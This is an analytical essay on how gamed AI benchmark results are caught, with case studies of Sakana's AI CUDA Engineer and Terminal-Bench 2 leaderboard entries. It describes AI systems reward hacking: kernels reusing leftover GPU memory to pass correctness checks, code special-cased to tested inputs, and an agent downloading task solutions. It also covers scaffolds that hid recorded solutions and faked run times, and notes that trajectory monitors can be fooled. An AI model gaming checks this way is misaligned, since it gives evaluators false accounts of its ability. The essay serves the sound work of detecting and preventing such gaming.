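# Relying on unpaid specialists to catch gamed AI evaluation results

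## What a gamed AI result is and why unpaid specialists are often the ones to find it

AI developers and researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a method for scoring the answers. A research community adopts a benchmark as a shared measure of some ability, such as school mathematics or software repair. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new AI tools and increasingly important in regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, they help determine which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk.

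A gamed result is a score or claim that overstates a system's ability because the system or its developer exploited the test. Such results often come to light only after publication, and the people who expose them are often unpaid specialists, including users of the system, academics, and engineers at rival companies. Many of them earn a salary, so "unpaid" here means that nobody commissioned or paid for the check.

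### How a benchmark result is made

In a software repair benchmark, for example, each task consists of a program with a known bug and a written description of what goes wrong. The harness is the code that gives tasks to an AI system, runs it and scores its output. For each attempt, it sets up a fresh copy of the program and starts the system on it. A language model on its own only produces text, so its developer surrounds it with an agent scaffold, which is software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and files and carries out the commands it writes. The model reads some files, edits others, runs the program and eventually stops. The trajectory is the full record of what the model read, wrote and ran during the attempt. After the model stops, the harness runs the program's own tests, and the attempt passes if the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

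*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes an attempt's trajectory from its outcome. The trajectory is the record of the attempt, and the outcome is the state of the world when it ends. For example, an agent may write "your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader that reads only the message will pass this attempt, so the grader has to query the database to catch the failure. The guide also notes that an agent's score measures the model and its scaffold together, so the same model can score differently with a different scaffold.

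The developer then combines the individual attempts into one number, and can choose how. An agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time. All three figures accurately describe the same agent, but a reader who sees only the headline cannot tell which one they are seeing. The developer finally announces the number in a paper, on a public leaderboard or in a product launch post, reducing a harness of perhaps thousands of lines and many trajectories to a percentage.

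### Four kinds of fault

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. This can happen without anyone intending it. A process that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will keep it even if the score comes from a flaw in the test harness, as happened with the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's system for writing faster code for graphics chips. It can be hard to tell a hack from a clever solution. Anthropic describes a simulated customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader recorded a failure, but Anthropic's engineers thought the solution served the customer better than the expected answer. A person has to read the record of what the model did to make that judgement.

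Developer cheating occurs when the person or company submitting a result, knowingly or not, gives the system answers or advantages that the rules forbid. Some entries on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, came with files that contained answers. In such cases the model may do nothing odd, since it uses the files its scaffold supplies, and an inspector who looks only at the finished work will find it correct.

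Leaked answers reach a model through its training data, because developers train on enormous quantities of web text and public benchmarks are on the web. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 could infer masked answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, in 57% of cases, well above chance. A model trained on the exam can recall an answer that the test's designers expected it to work out, possibly without anyone having broken a rule.

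Wrong answer keys and faulty tests are errors rather than gaming, and they can lower a score as easily as raise it. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grading code accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. Anthropic mentions a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, though the tests checked only one location. The people who find such errors tend to be the ones who find cheating, because both involve comparing the question, the key, the grading code and the system's output.

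Wrong keys are also the easiest of these faults to count. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite an earlier estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, though in the annotated copy they used for their own tests the labels marked 88 of 997 questions, nearly 9%. Errors on this scale can reorder a ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, stood third from the bottom on GSM8K before the questions were corrected and second from the top afterwards. (The 5% is sometimes stretched too far: Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news item about the work, applies it to benchmarks in general, whereas the paper gives it for the questions in GSM8K.)

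Truong and colleagues wanted to spare experts from reading every question. Their method uses a table of how each model did on each question. If the average score is a fair summary of a model's ability, as leaderboards assume, models that do well overall should be more likely to get any particular question right. When strong models miss a question and weak models' answers are marked correct, the method flags the question for a person to read. The team applied it to nine benchmarks and had reviewers examine the fifty most suspicious questions in each. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical exams and a native speaker for the Thai one. On the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real flaws. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed.

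This saves a lot of labour, but it has limits. The 84% is the share of flagged questions that turned out to be bad, not the share of bad questions that the method catches. The statistics also need answers from many models; Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. And because the method looks for odd questions, it has no obvious way to expose a single developer whose scaffold contains the answers. Grading faults still take the most work to check, since a reviewer has to read what the models wrote as well as the question and its key. When the team reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded by one public leaderboard, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading faults. They found that a language model could do a good first pass on these, with 98% precision, but human experts still confirmed its judgements.

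### Why checks before publication miss these faults

A result in a research paper normally goes through peer review, in which other researchers assess the manuscript. Reviewers mostly read and rarely run the code, perhaps because they have little time. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) collected surveys in which reviewers reported typically spending between five and eight and a half hours on each manuscript. That may be enough time to judge an argument, but it is hardly enough to install a harness, get access to a model, pay for the computing and read several hundred trajectories.

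A developer can announce a score in a launch post without a reviewer. Wohnig and colleagues contrast this with school and professional examinations, which have invigilators, identity checks and appeals. In AI, they write, teams may train on the test set, submit as often as they like and report the results that suit them, often within current norms. They want a testing system that does not depend on "courtesy or goodwill". Their position paper promotes their own platform, PeerBench, so the remedy deserves some caution, but the contrast with human examinations does not depend on it.

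Outsiders also often lack access to the most useful evidence. Developers often publish a score but withhold the trajectories, which may contain proprietary prompts or reveal the test to competitors. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by a software vendor, describes an Anthropic engineer who measured what looked like a substantial gain for a newer model. Before sharing the result with the company's research team, he checked the trajectories and found that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. An insider caught this problem before anyone relied on the number, but someone with only the two scores could not have caught it.

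Few benchmark owners have much reason to keep their own tests in order. Wohnig and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets lower status than work on models. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the GSM8K study, told Stanford HAI that most benchmark developers acknowledge the need for more reliable measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. Keeping the questions secret reduces leaks, but it also means that only the owner can inspect them.

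So the checking is left to people who have their own reasons to do it. For example, a user can't reproduce the advertised performance on her machine, or a competitor wonders how a smaller firm outranked it on a leaderboard.

### What unpaid checking amounts to in science

No comparable estimate exists for AI evaluation, but peer review gives a sense of how much expert checking a field can get without paying for it directly. Aczel and colleagues estimated that reviewers spent about 131 million hours on 21.8 million reviews in 2020. They started with the 4.7 million articles that one large database listed for that year and assumed that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send out for review, that an accepted manuscript takes three reviews and a rejected one two, and that each review takes six hours. At academic salaries, the work done by reviewers in the United States alone was worth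 about $1.5 billion.

The figure is rough because it relies on reviewers' recollections of their hours and informed guesses about the acceptance rate, although Aczel and colleagues deliberately chose low values. Whether the work is unpaid is also disputed. Aczel and colleagues accept that universities and research institutes probably pay for the time. Andrew Preston, who co-founded Publons, a service that records reviewers' work, told Chemistry World that reviewing is part of an academic's job and that paying for it directly could create undesirable incentives. The same arguments could apply to many people who check AI results on an employer's time.

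Peer review differs from the checking of AI results in how reviewers are found, and this matters more than the money. A journal editor asks a particular person to review a paper, but nobody asks a particular engineer to examine a launch post, so everyone who could examine it may assume that someone else will.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave this situation its standard mathematical form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), which analyses a game where one volunteer is enough to provide a good that everybody enjoys. Suppose N people would each gain b if anyone checks a result, and whoever checks gives up c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without talking to each other. If everyone leaves the checking to someone else, they all miss out on b.

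Let q be the probability that any one person does not check. A person who checks receives b − c for certain. A person who stays out receives b unless all N − 1 others stay out too, which gives an expected gain of b(1 − q^(N−1)). In a symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same rule and no one gains by departing from it, the two amounts must be equal. Hence q^(N−1) = c/b, and the chance that nobody checks, q^N, is

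(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The figures below are for a case where the burden of a check is a fifth of what the correct result is worth to each person (c/b = 0.2).

| People able to check (N) | Chance that a given person checks | Expected number of checkers | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | just under 20% |

As N grows, the last column approaches 20%. A larger crowd does not bring more checkers, because each member relies more on the others. If all ten people in the second row followed the common rule that is best for the group, each would check with a probability of about 35%, and the result would go unchecked only about 1% of the time. Diekmann discussed this solution, called superrationality, and observed that it is not an equilibrium, because once the others follow the rule, each person does better by not checking.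 The game also has equilibria in which one particular person checks and the others rely on that person, but strangers have no obvious way to settle who it should be, whereas at a journal the editor decides.

The model's assumptions only partly fit AI evaluation. It gives everyone the same costs and benefits, forbids communication and treats one check as enough. Engineers do communicate, on public bug trackers for instance, and Diekmann himself found that communication changes the game. The effort required also varies widely, since a person who already runs the harness every day can check a result with far less work than a newcomer. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) argues that such inequality helps, presumably because it makes one person the natural candidate. Assuming that one check is enough,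 however, makes the model too optimistic, as the 16 GSM8K questions that survived an earlier revision show.

*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in the laboratory that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, as predicted. The prediction that larger groups are also more likely to end up with no volunteer at all has not held up well in experiments.

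The ratio c/b matters more than the number of people who could check a result. Because b is the benefit to one person, it may be very small for any single engineer even when a correct result is worth a great deal to the public. If checking takes more effort than the answer is worth to each person, the model predicts that nobody will check, however many people could.

People are more likely to check a result if doing so brings a private reward, such as a reputation for rigour, the pleasure of showing up a rival or a better chance of a job. Suppose everyone who checks receives a reward r, which reduces the net cost of checking to c − r. If r covers half the cost in the example above, the chance that nobody among ten people checks drops from 17% to about 8%. Anyone for whom r is larger than c no longer faces the dilemma and will check whatever the others do.

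Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for people who want to be the one who helps. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus. Any member with a bonus could give up a small sum to help the member without one, and only one donor was needed. Subjects could volunteer immediately, wait or decline. Those who volunteered immediately, when waiting might have let someone else pay, evidently wanted to be the one who helped. They made up 22% of subjects when helping cost $1 and donors stayed anonymous, and 36% when the experimenters named the donors afterwards. When helping cost $4, the shares were 15% and 19%.

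Even the lowest of these shares reverses the effect of group size. If 15% of capable people are eager to check, the chance that a group contains none of them is about 20% for a group of ten but below 1% for a group of thirty. This helps explain why volunteers so often catch faults in famous results. However, recognition had much less effect in the experiment when the cost was high, and the experiment involved only a few dollars and no skill, whereas examining a harness can take days.

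### Supply and sufficiency

This raises two separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is whether unpaid checking can last, which depends on c and r. Checks take more work as tasks and their trajectories get longer, which raises c. The reward, r, may shrink as exposed errors become familiar news, and it has never been evenly spread. People earn a reputation for overturning a celebrated claim but almost nothing for spending a week confirming that an ordinary score is correct.

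Even a secure supply of volunteers may not be enough. Volunteers cannot read trajectories that a developer withholds, and they may finish after a regulator or customer has already acted on the result. A rival's interest in a result also has little to do with how much public harm an error in it would cause. Bergstrom and colleagues find that eager volunteers overcome free-riding "unless widespread participation is needed". Debunking one claim takes one determined person, but several hundred technical results published together each need a check by someone with the right training and a reason to choose that result over a more interesting one.

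## The AI CUDA Engineer: outside users disprove a speed-up claim

On Thursday 20 February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for graphics chips. The company claimed that this code ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana published the code. By the following Monday, users who ran it had shown that one of the most impressive results was false, and the company had apologised.

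### Kernels and how KernelBench scores them

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch comes with ready-made kernels, and engineers who want more speed write their own in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Few people can do this well. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* gives the example of a researcher who prototypes an idea for a more efficient language model in PyTorch and finds that it runs five times slower than the standard design. Without a good kernel, the researcher can't tell whether the idea works.

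Sakana tested its system on KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written kernels. *CudaForge* (2025), a paper on a later kernel-writing system, describes the benchmark's 250 tasks: 100 basic operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch. The benchmark runs the reference and the new kernel on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs match, it divides the reference's running time by the kernel's to get the speed-up. A speed-up of 2 means the kernel takes half as long as the reference, and anything below 1 means it is slower.

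*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical report, describes how the system searched for fast kernels. Language models first translated the reference into a working kernel, then proposed variants, four at a time. The harness tested each variant, and the system showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round. The system would therefore keep a kernel that reached a high speed by cheating and show it to the models as the best example to follow.

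The typical gains in the report were much smaller than the headline claim of 10 to 100 times. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times across all 250. The headline claim rested on a few extreme results. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

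### The test that exposed the fault

The X user @main_horse tried a kernel, probably the one for triangular matrices, that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, and found that it was about three times slower. The user then ran the PyTorch reference and the new kernel in both orders. The kernel passed the correctness check only when the reference ran first.

A correct kernel computes its answer from its inputs, so what ran before it should not matter. But a GPU does not normally erase memory when a program has finished with it. If the reference runs first, its answer can remain in memory, and the harness may then assign the same memory to the new kernel's output. A kernel that writes little or nothing there will appear to have produced the right answer very quickly. If the kernel runs first, the reference's answer is not yet in memory. The order test therefore pointed to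 reuse of that answer, and the user could see this without understanding every line of the kernel.

Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, found a bug in the original code. He also said that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have made the company stop and think. The technical report contains a similar warning sign. In its smaller experiments on the triangular-matrix task, the best speed-ups were 2.0 and about 4.4, far below 147.

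Sakana published a false result even though its staff knew about this kind of cheating and had looked for it. According to Halfacree's original article, they had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also wrote that they had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test.

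By 24 February Sakana had issued a statement, which Halfacree added to his article. The company admitted that its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised to its readers and promised a revised paper. In an amended version of the report, Lange and colleagues thanked @main_horse by name but said the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases", which, like the earlier wording, gives no figure.

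The correction reached specialists quickly. In *Import AI 401*, a newsletter dated the same Monday, Clark reported both the speed-ups and the cheating, though still under a headline about "dramatically more efficient" kernels. A November 2025 copy of Sakana's own web page still advertised the 381-fold and 147-fold speed-ups.

### The speed-ups that survived

Sakana CEO David Ha said preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, or speed-ups of about 1.1x to 2x, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Techmeme in *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, that September. They ran an updated system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they left out the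 tasks they considered contaminated.

Their appendix lists 88 contaminated tasks with faults that the order test would not have caught. One task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix. This only requires scaling each row, but the PyTorch reference carried out a full matrix multiplication. A kernel that scaled the rows was 51 times faster and gave the right answer, but a programmer could have removed most of the waste by rewriting the reference. Another task ended with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to 1. Each list had only one number, so the result was always 1. The kernel filled in that constant instead of doing the computation and was 124 times faster.

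How much of the 3.13 was illusory depends on which tasks one counts as flawed. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, had published a review of KernelBench six days before Sakana's announcement and found roughly 40 problematic tasks. Sakana cited that review in its original report but used the tasks unchanged. The revised paper's longer list comes largely from asking a language model which references were inefficient, and some of those references may resemble code that people use. Even so, 1.49 is within the range Ha had given.

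Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on a new set of tests with more varied inputs for the calculations a network makes when it is used, and smaller ones for the calculations needed to train it. Some kernels had been tuned too closely to the test. Those for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes that were not used during the search, while one for a more complex operation kept its advantage. The team also used language models to screen out bad kernels before testing. These screeners were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so they are useful as a filter but cannot replace running the code.

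The archive of about 30,000 kernels is still in use, but using it takes extra work. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a new system with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked correct, checked it for gaming and, if it failed, moved on to the next.

### A speed limit for KernelBench

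KernelBench's maintainers later released a repaired version. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common forms of reward hacking, including kernels that compute nothing and reuse the reference's answer from memory. It also recommends comparing every claimed time with the fastest time the chip could physically achieve.

The lab's example is the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100, the chip Sakana used. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices in and out of memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum total time is 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel with a shorter measured time has not done the work. For a kernel to be truly 150 times faster than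 PyTorch on this task, PyTorch would have to take more than 20 milliseconds and use less than 1% of the chip's capacity, which is hard to believe because ordinary matrix multiplication is one of the most heavily tuned operations in computing.

The calculation needs only the size of the task and the chip's data sheet, so a test harness can run it automatically to flag suspect results. It won't detect a believable 1.5x speed-up obtained by cheating, or a kernel that beats an inefficient reference implementation.

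The lab also thanked Tri Dao, a specialist known for writing fast GPU code, for noticing that dozens of the tasks finished in microseconds. In runs that short, starting the kernel takes up much of the measured time, which hides the difference between good and bad code. The maintainers enlarged the tasks so that most would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation now runs about 530 times longer. They also added more varied random inputs and repaired many of the tasks that METR had criticised. However, they warned that new exploits keep appearing and advised people to inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand.

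### Held-out tests in 2026

AI systems have become much better at writing kernels since then, though gaming continues. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, reported that its kernels placed in both categories of a contest at the MLSys conference, one for agents working alone and one for agents directed by humans.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three recent models improve kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple chip. In each round, a model proposed a new kernel, which replaced the current one if it was faster on a few test settings, such as particular input sizes. After the search ended, Gallego ran the winner once on a held-out setting that had not been used for scoring. Of the 53 kernels that had clearly beaten the starting version on the test settings, 16 (30%) were not faster than it on the held-out one. Four of these failures appear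 below, with speed-ups measured against the starting kernel.

| Model and task | Test settings | Held-out setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the case tested |
| GPT-5.5, a 3D Fourier transform | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for the sizes tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, another proof step | 36.5 | Wrong answer | An error in code that the tests never ran |
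| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting numbers into groups | 6.87 | 1.02 | A method suited only to evenly spread data |

Nobody had told the models to game the test. Gallego attributes 11 of the 16 failures to kernels that treated the tested settings as special cases, and three to methods that happened to suit the test data. The other two were harmless because the starting kernel was already close to the chip's limit on the held-out setting. The study used one chip and a single search for each model and task, so the 30% figure is rough.

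Gallego also gives a mathematical reason to distrust a score after a search has used it many times. Suppose a harness tests kernels on N randomly chosen settings, scores can vary over a range B, and the search receives k bits of feedback. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the kernel's true average by no more than

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

A ten-round search receives ten bits of feedback if each round reveals only whether the new kernel beat the old one. With three settings and 95% confidence, r is 1.33B, which is larger than the entire range of possible scores, so the measured score guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings, but the original KernelBench used one input configuration per task. The formula describes the worst case, and most of Gallego's kernels did carry over to the held-out setting, but the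 harness's score could not show which ones would.

A held-out test works only if the models can't guess the setting. Gallego had accidentally revealed it in three task descriptions, and some models wrote special code for it and passed. When he repeated those searches without revealing the setting, the special code disappeared, and one kernel's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

### Why detection was quick, and what private code would have changed

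In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, checking Sakana's claim took little effort and offered a good deal of recognition. Anyone with a suitable GPU could download the kernel and run two programs in both orders. The claim attracted people who write such code for a living because they knew that simple code rarely beats PyTorch by a factor of 150. A claimed speed-up of 1.3 would have drawn much less interest. Sakana's harness had marked more than 17,000 kernels as correct, but users could discredit the headline by examining one famous kernel. Sakana's paid staff then took about seven months to work out which of the other results were sound, with METR's earlier review as a guide.

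If Sakana had kept its code private, outsiders would still have had reason to doubt the results. The KernelBench tasks were public, so an expert could have compared the claimed times with the chip's physical limit, and METR's review would have cast doubt on the wasteful references. But nobody outside the company could have run the order test, and Sakana could have told sceptics that its method was better than theirs. Rivals who failed to match the results would not have known whether Sakana's claim or their own work was wrong. Correcting the claim would have depended on Sakana's staff, who had already caught one version of this exploit and missed the next, or on a customer who bought the system and found that nothing ran faster.

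## Terminal-Bench 2: cheating found by a rival developer and a university team

Users discredited Sakana's headline claim by running one kernel. An entry on an agent leaderboard such as Terminal-Bench 2's is harder to check, because it combines several hundred attempts at different tasks and uses a scaffold that its developer may not fully publish. In March and April 2026, outsiders showed that three high-scoring entries on that leaderboard had used recorded solutions, copies of the tests or answers taken from the internet.

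### The benchmark and the value of first place

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks that an AI agent must complete on a command line, a text interface for giving instructions to a computer. In one task, the agent must recover a password from a deleted file. In another, it must find the best move in a chess position. Each task runs in a container, a software environment with its own files and programs. Before release, reviewers spent an average of about three hours on each task, and the maintainers had an AI agent try to cheat on every one. But the benchmark is public and agents have internet access while they work, so an agent may find a solution online.

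Developers run the benchmark themselves and submit their results. According to the Terminal-Bench maintainers' *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), a good score gives a developer credibility and helps users decide which agent to adopt. Much of the competition is between scaffolds, since a start-up can build its agent on a model it rents from a larger company. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared scaffolds running the same OpenAI model and found that switching from OpenAI's Codex to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by as much as 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget for each task eliminated this difference, so they concluded that it came from running out of time rather than from a lack of ability.

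Time limits had already caused a dispute in September 2025. OpenBlock Labs, a start-up, submitted a score for its agent OB-1 that seemed good enough for first place on the original Terminal-Bench. The maintainers then found that the company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most had a limit of five minutes. This gave OB-1 more time on 75 tasks, less on three and the same on two. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote and drew up a checklist for approving entries, but they believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith. The company reran the benchmark with the correct limits, and by 10 September OB-1 was back in first place.

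### Recorded solutions inside OB-1

OB-1 also led the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard on 13 March 2026, when a competitor published an examination of its code, *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026). Monk Z works on Ante, an AI agent that had twice held first place, and had tested Ante by having it inspect some recent submissions "as a fun exercise". Using an agent probably mattered, because OB-1's main program file had more than 600,000 lines, largely taken from Google's open-source Gemini CLI.

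The package contained 48 files, each a recording of a successful attempt at one of the benchmark's tasks, with the model's responses, its commands and their results. The recordings covered more than half of the 89 tasks and about 8.3 hours of work. They dated from 24 February to 6 March, and OpenBlock's entry reached the leaderboard on 7 March. When the scaffold ran a task that had a recording, it gave the model the file's location and a suggestion to use it as guidance. The package also held eight guides to particular kinds of task, some with working code.

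The scaffold also concealed its use of the recordings. It disguised the setting that switched them on, and it delayed the end of a run so that the agent appeared to have worked for a plausible length of time. Old recordings could be left in a package by mistake, but the disguise and the delay are unlikely to have been accidental.

Monk Z complained that OpenBlock had hidden the recordings and guides from people who would read the score as a measure of how well OB-1 solved unfamiliar problems. Monk Z did not object to the material itself. Developers can learn a lot from recorded runs, and a scaffold may reasonably include specialist notes if its developer declares them. A program that flagged every package containing guides would therefore also flag honest entries, so somebody has to decide whether the developer disclosed the help and whether the rules allow it.

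Monk Z looked into the result for amusement and to test a product, but also argued that benchmarks are public goods. Developers use the scores to judge whether their own approach is working, and a false first place may persuade them to abandon a sound design. A competitor also gains when a rival loses its place, which is a good reason to verify the accusation. Others could do so because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had kept a copy of key parts of the software that OpenBlock deleted after the run. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologized publicly.

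The exposure came only six days after the submission, but conditions were favourable. The entry attracted attention because it was in first place, and Monk Z already had a tool that could read a large program. If OpenBlock had run OB-1 only on its own servers, or if the archive had missed the package, Monk Z would have had little to inspect.

### Searching thousands of trajectories with Meerkat

In April a university team exposed two more entries by searching thousands of agent trajectories with Meerkat, a tool it introduced in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Meerkat groups similar trajectories, and an AI agent then searches the groups for signs of misconduct.

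The usefulness of this depends on how common the misconduct is. If it appears in a share p of an entry's trajectories, someone who reads n of them at random will see at least one case with a probability of about

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% of trajectories contain cheating, a reader must check 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a case, and each may contain dozens of commands. A single case may still look like an odd choice by the model. The scaffold is a more likely cause if the same step recurs across many tasks, but a reader can only notice this by comparing trajectories.

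One entry, an agent called Pilot from the company QuantFlow, scored 82.9%. In 415 of its 429 trajectories, the agent read the tests that the harness would use to grade it. Tests do not always contain the answer, but an agent that reads them can see exactly what the harness will check. Anyone who opened one trajectory at random would have had a 97% chance of finding the evidence. A person who knew that an agent should not have those files could have done this check in minutes.

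QuantFlow had copied each task's tests into the container while setting up its agent. The company told the maintainers that this was an accident, and that it had adapted its own automatic testing software without removing the instruction to copy the tests. The 415 trajectories can't show whether that is true, because an accidental copy and a deliberate one would both appear in nearly every run. The maintainers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to submit again.

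ForgeCode, another agent, scored 81.8%. It began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file. Stein and colleagues estimated a corrected score of about 71.7%, which would drop ForgeCode to 14th place. The maintainers scored the affected attempts as zero. Their announcement includes explanations from OpenBlock and QuantFlow but none from ForgeCode.

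### New rules for the leaderboard

After these discoveries, Terminal-Bench's maintainers announced that developers would have to submit a trajectory for every successful attempt. An AI judge would check the trajectories for reward hacking, which on this benchmark usually means finding a solution online. Any attempt that involved reward hacking would score zero. The maintainers define cheating separately, as altering the benchmark to an agent's advantage or giving the agent information about particular tasks. When they find it, they take down the whole submission at once, then decide case by case whether the organisation may return.

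Reward hacking and cheating carry different penalties, so the boundary between them matters, and ForgeCode fell close to it. The agent downloaded the solutions itself, as a model might do on its own initiative, but it did so during a preparatory step that the scaffold always ran. The maintainers listed the case under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking. An AI judge can establish that an agent downloaded a solution, but deciding how much responsibility belongs to the developer requires knowing how the scaffold works and what its makers intended.

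Submitters may challenge the judge's findings, and the maintainers promised to publish the judge so that developers could check their entries before uploading them. Publishing it is fair to honest developers, but it also lets dishonest ones test ways to avoid detection. The judge also depends on trajectories that developers supply, and a company willing to disguise a setting in its software might edit the record of a run.

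Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, cite several studies in which AI monitors that judge trajectories proved unreliable or easy to fool. They also object that monitoring adds to the expense of every run and finds a weakness only after an agent has exploited it. They prefer to inspect the benchmark beforehand.

The maintainers do not claim that the judge is sufficient. They check automatically for entries with the wrong settings, but they also "rely on the community to help us retroactively detect" cheating. Outsiders therefore still do much of the searching for the kind of cheating found in OB-1 and Pilot. Compulsory trajectories should make that search easier.

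### Version 2.1 and faults that lowered scores

Meanwhile, other users had been reporting tasks that made agents look worse than they were. Version 2.1 of the benchmark, released on 6 May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task asked for a query written for PostgreSQL, but its tests expected the output of a different database system.

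Three hours of review per task could not have prevented the nine failures caused by outside changes, because those tasks worked when the reviewers saw them. Kelly Buchanan and colleagues therefore treat a benchmark as software that needs maintenance. Their method, continuous validation, uses a language model to look for defects in the tasks, along with automatic checks like those programmers run whenever they change their code. Buchanan also led the work on version 2.1, so the study is the maintainers' own assessment of their repairs.

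The team compared the old and new versions using 19 agents. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, with the largest gain for Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold running Claude Opus 4.6. No agent had solved several of the old tasks, but at least one agent solved every task in version 2.1. The faulty tasks had also wasted money, because companies charge for tokens, the units of text that models process. Of the tokens used in failed attempts at the changed tasks, 28.8% went on work that proved solvable in version 2.1.

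The ranking hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the number of places that an agent moved and n is the number of agents, and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

They found a value of 0.958. With 19 agents, the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. The faulty tasks would rarely have misled a customer choosing between agents. They would have been a bigger problem for a regulator checking whether any system had passed a fixed level of ability, because the error in some scores was larger than the correction to ForgeCode's.

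Many of the repairs began with reports from users. The largest contribution came from Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Its own corrected version of the benchmark helped with 11 of the 28 tasks. The maintainers also thanked Anthropic, several other companies and two Stanford laboratories.

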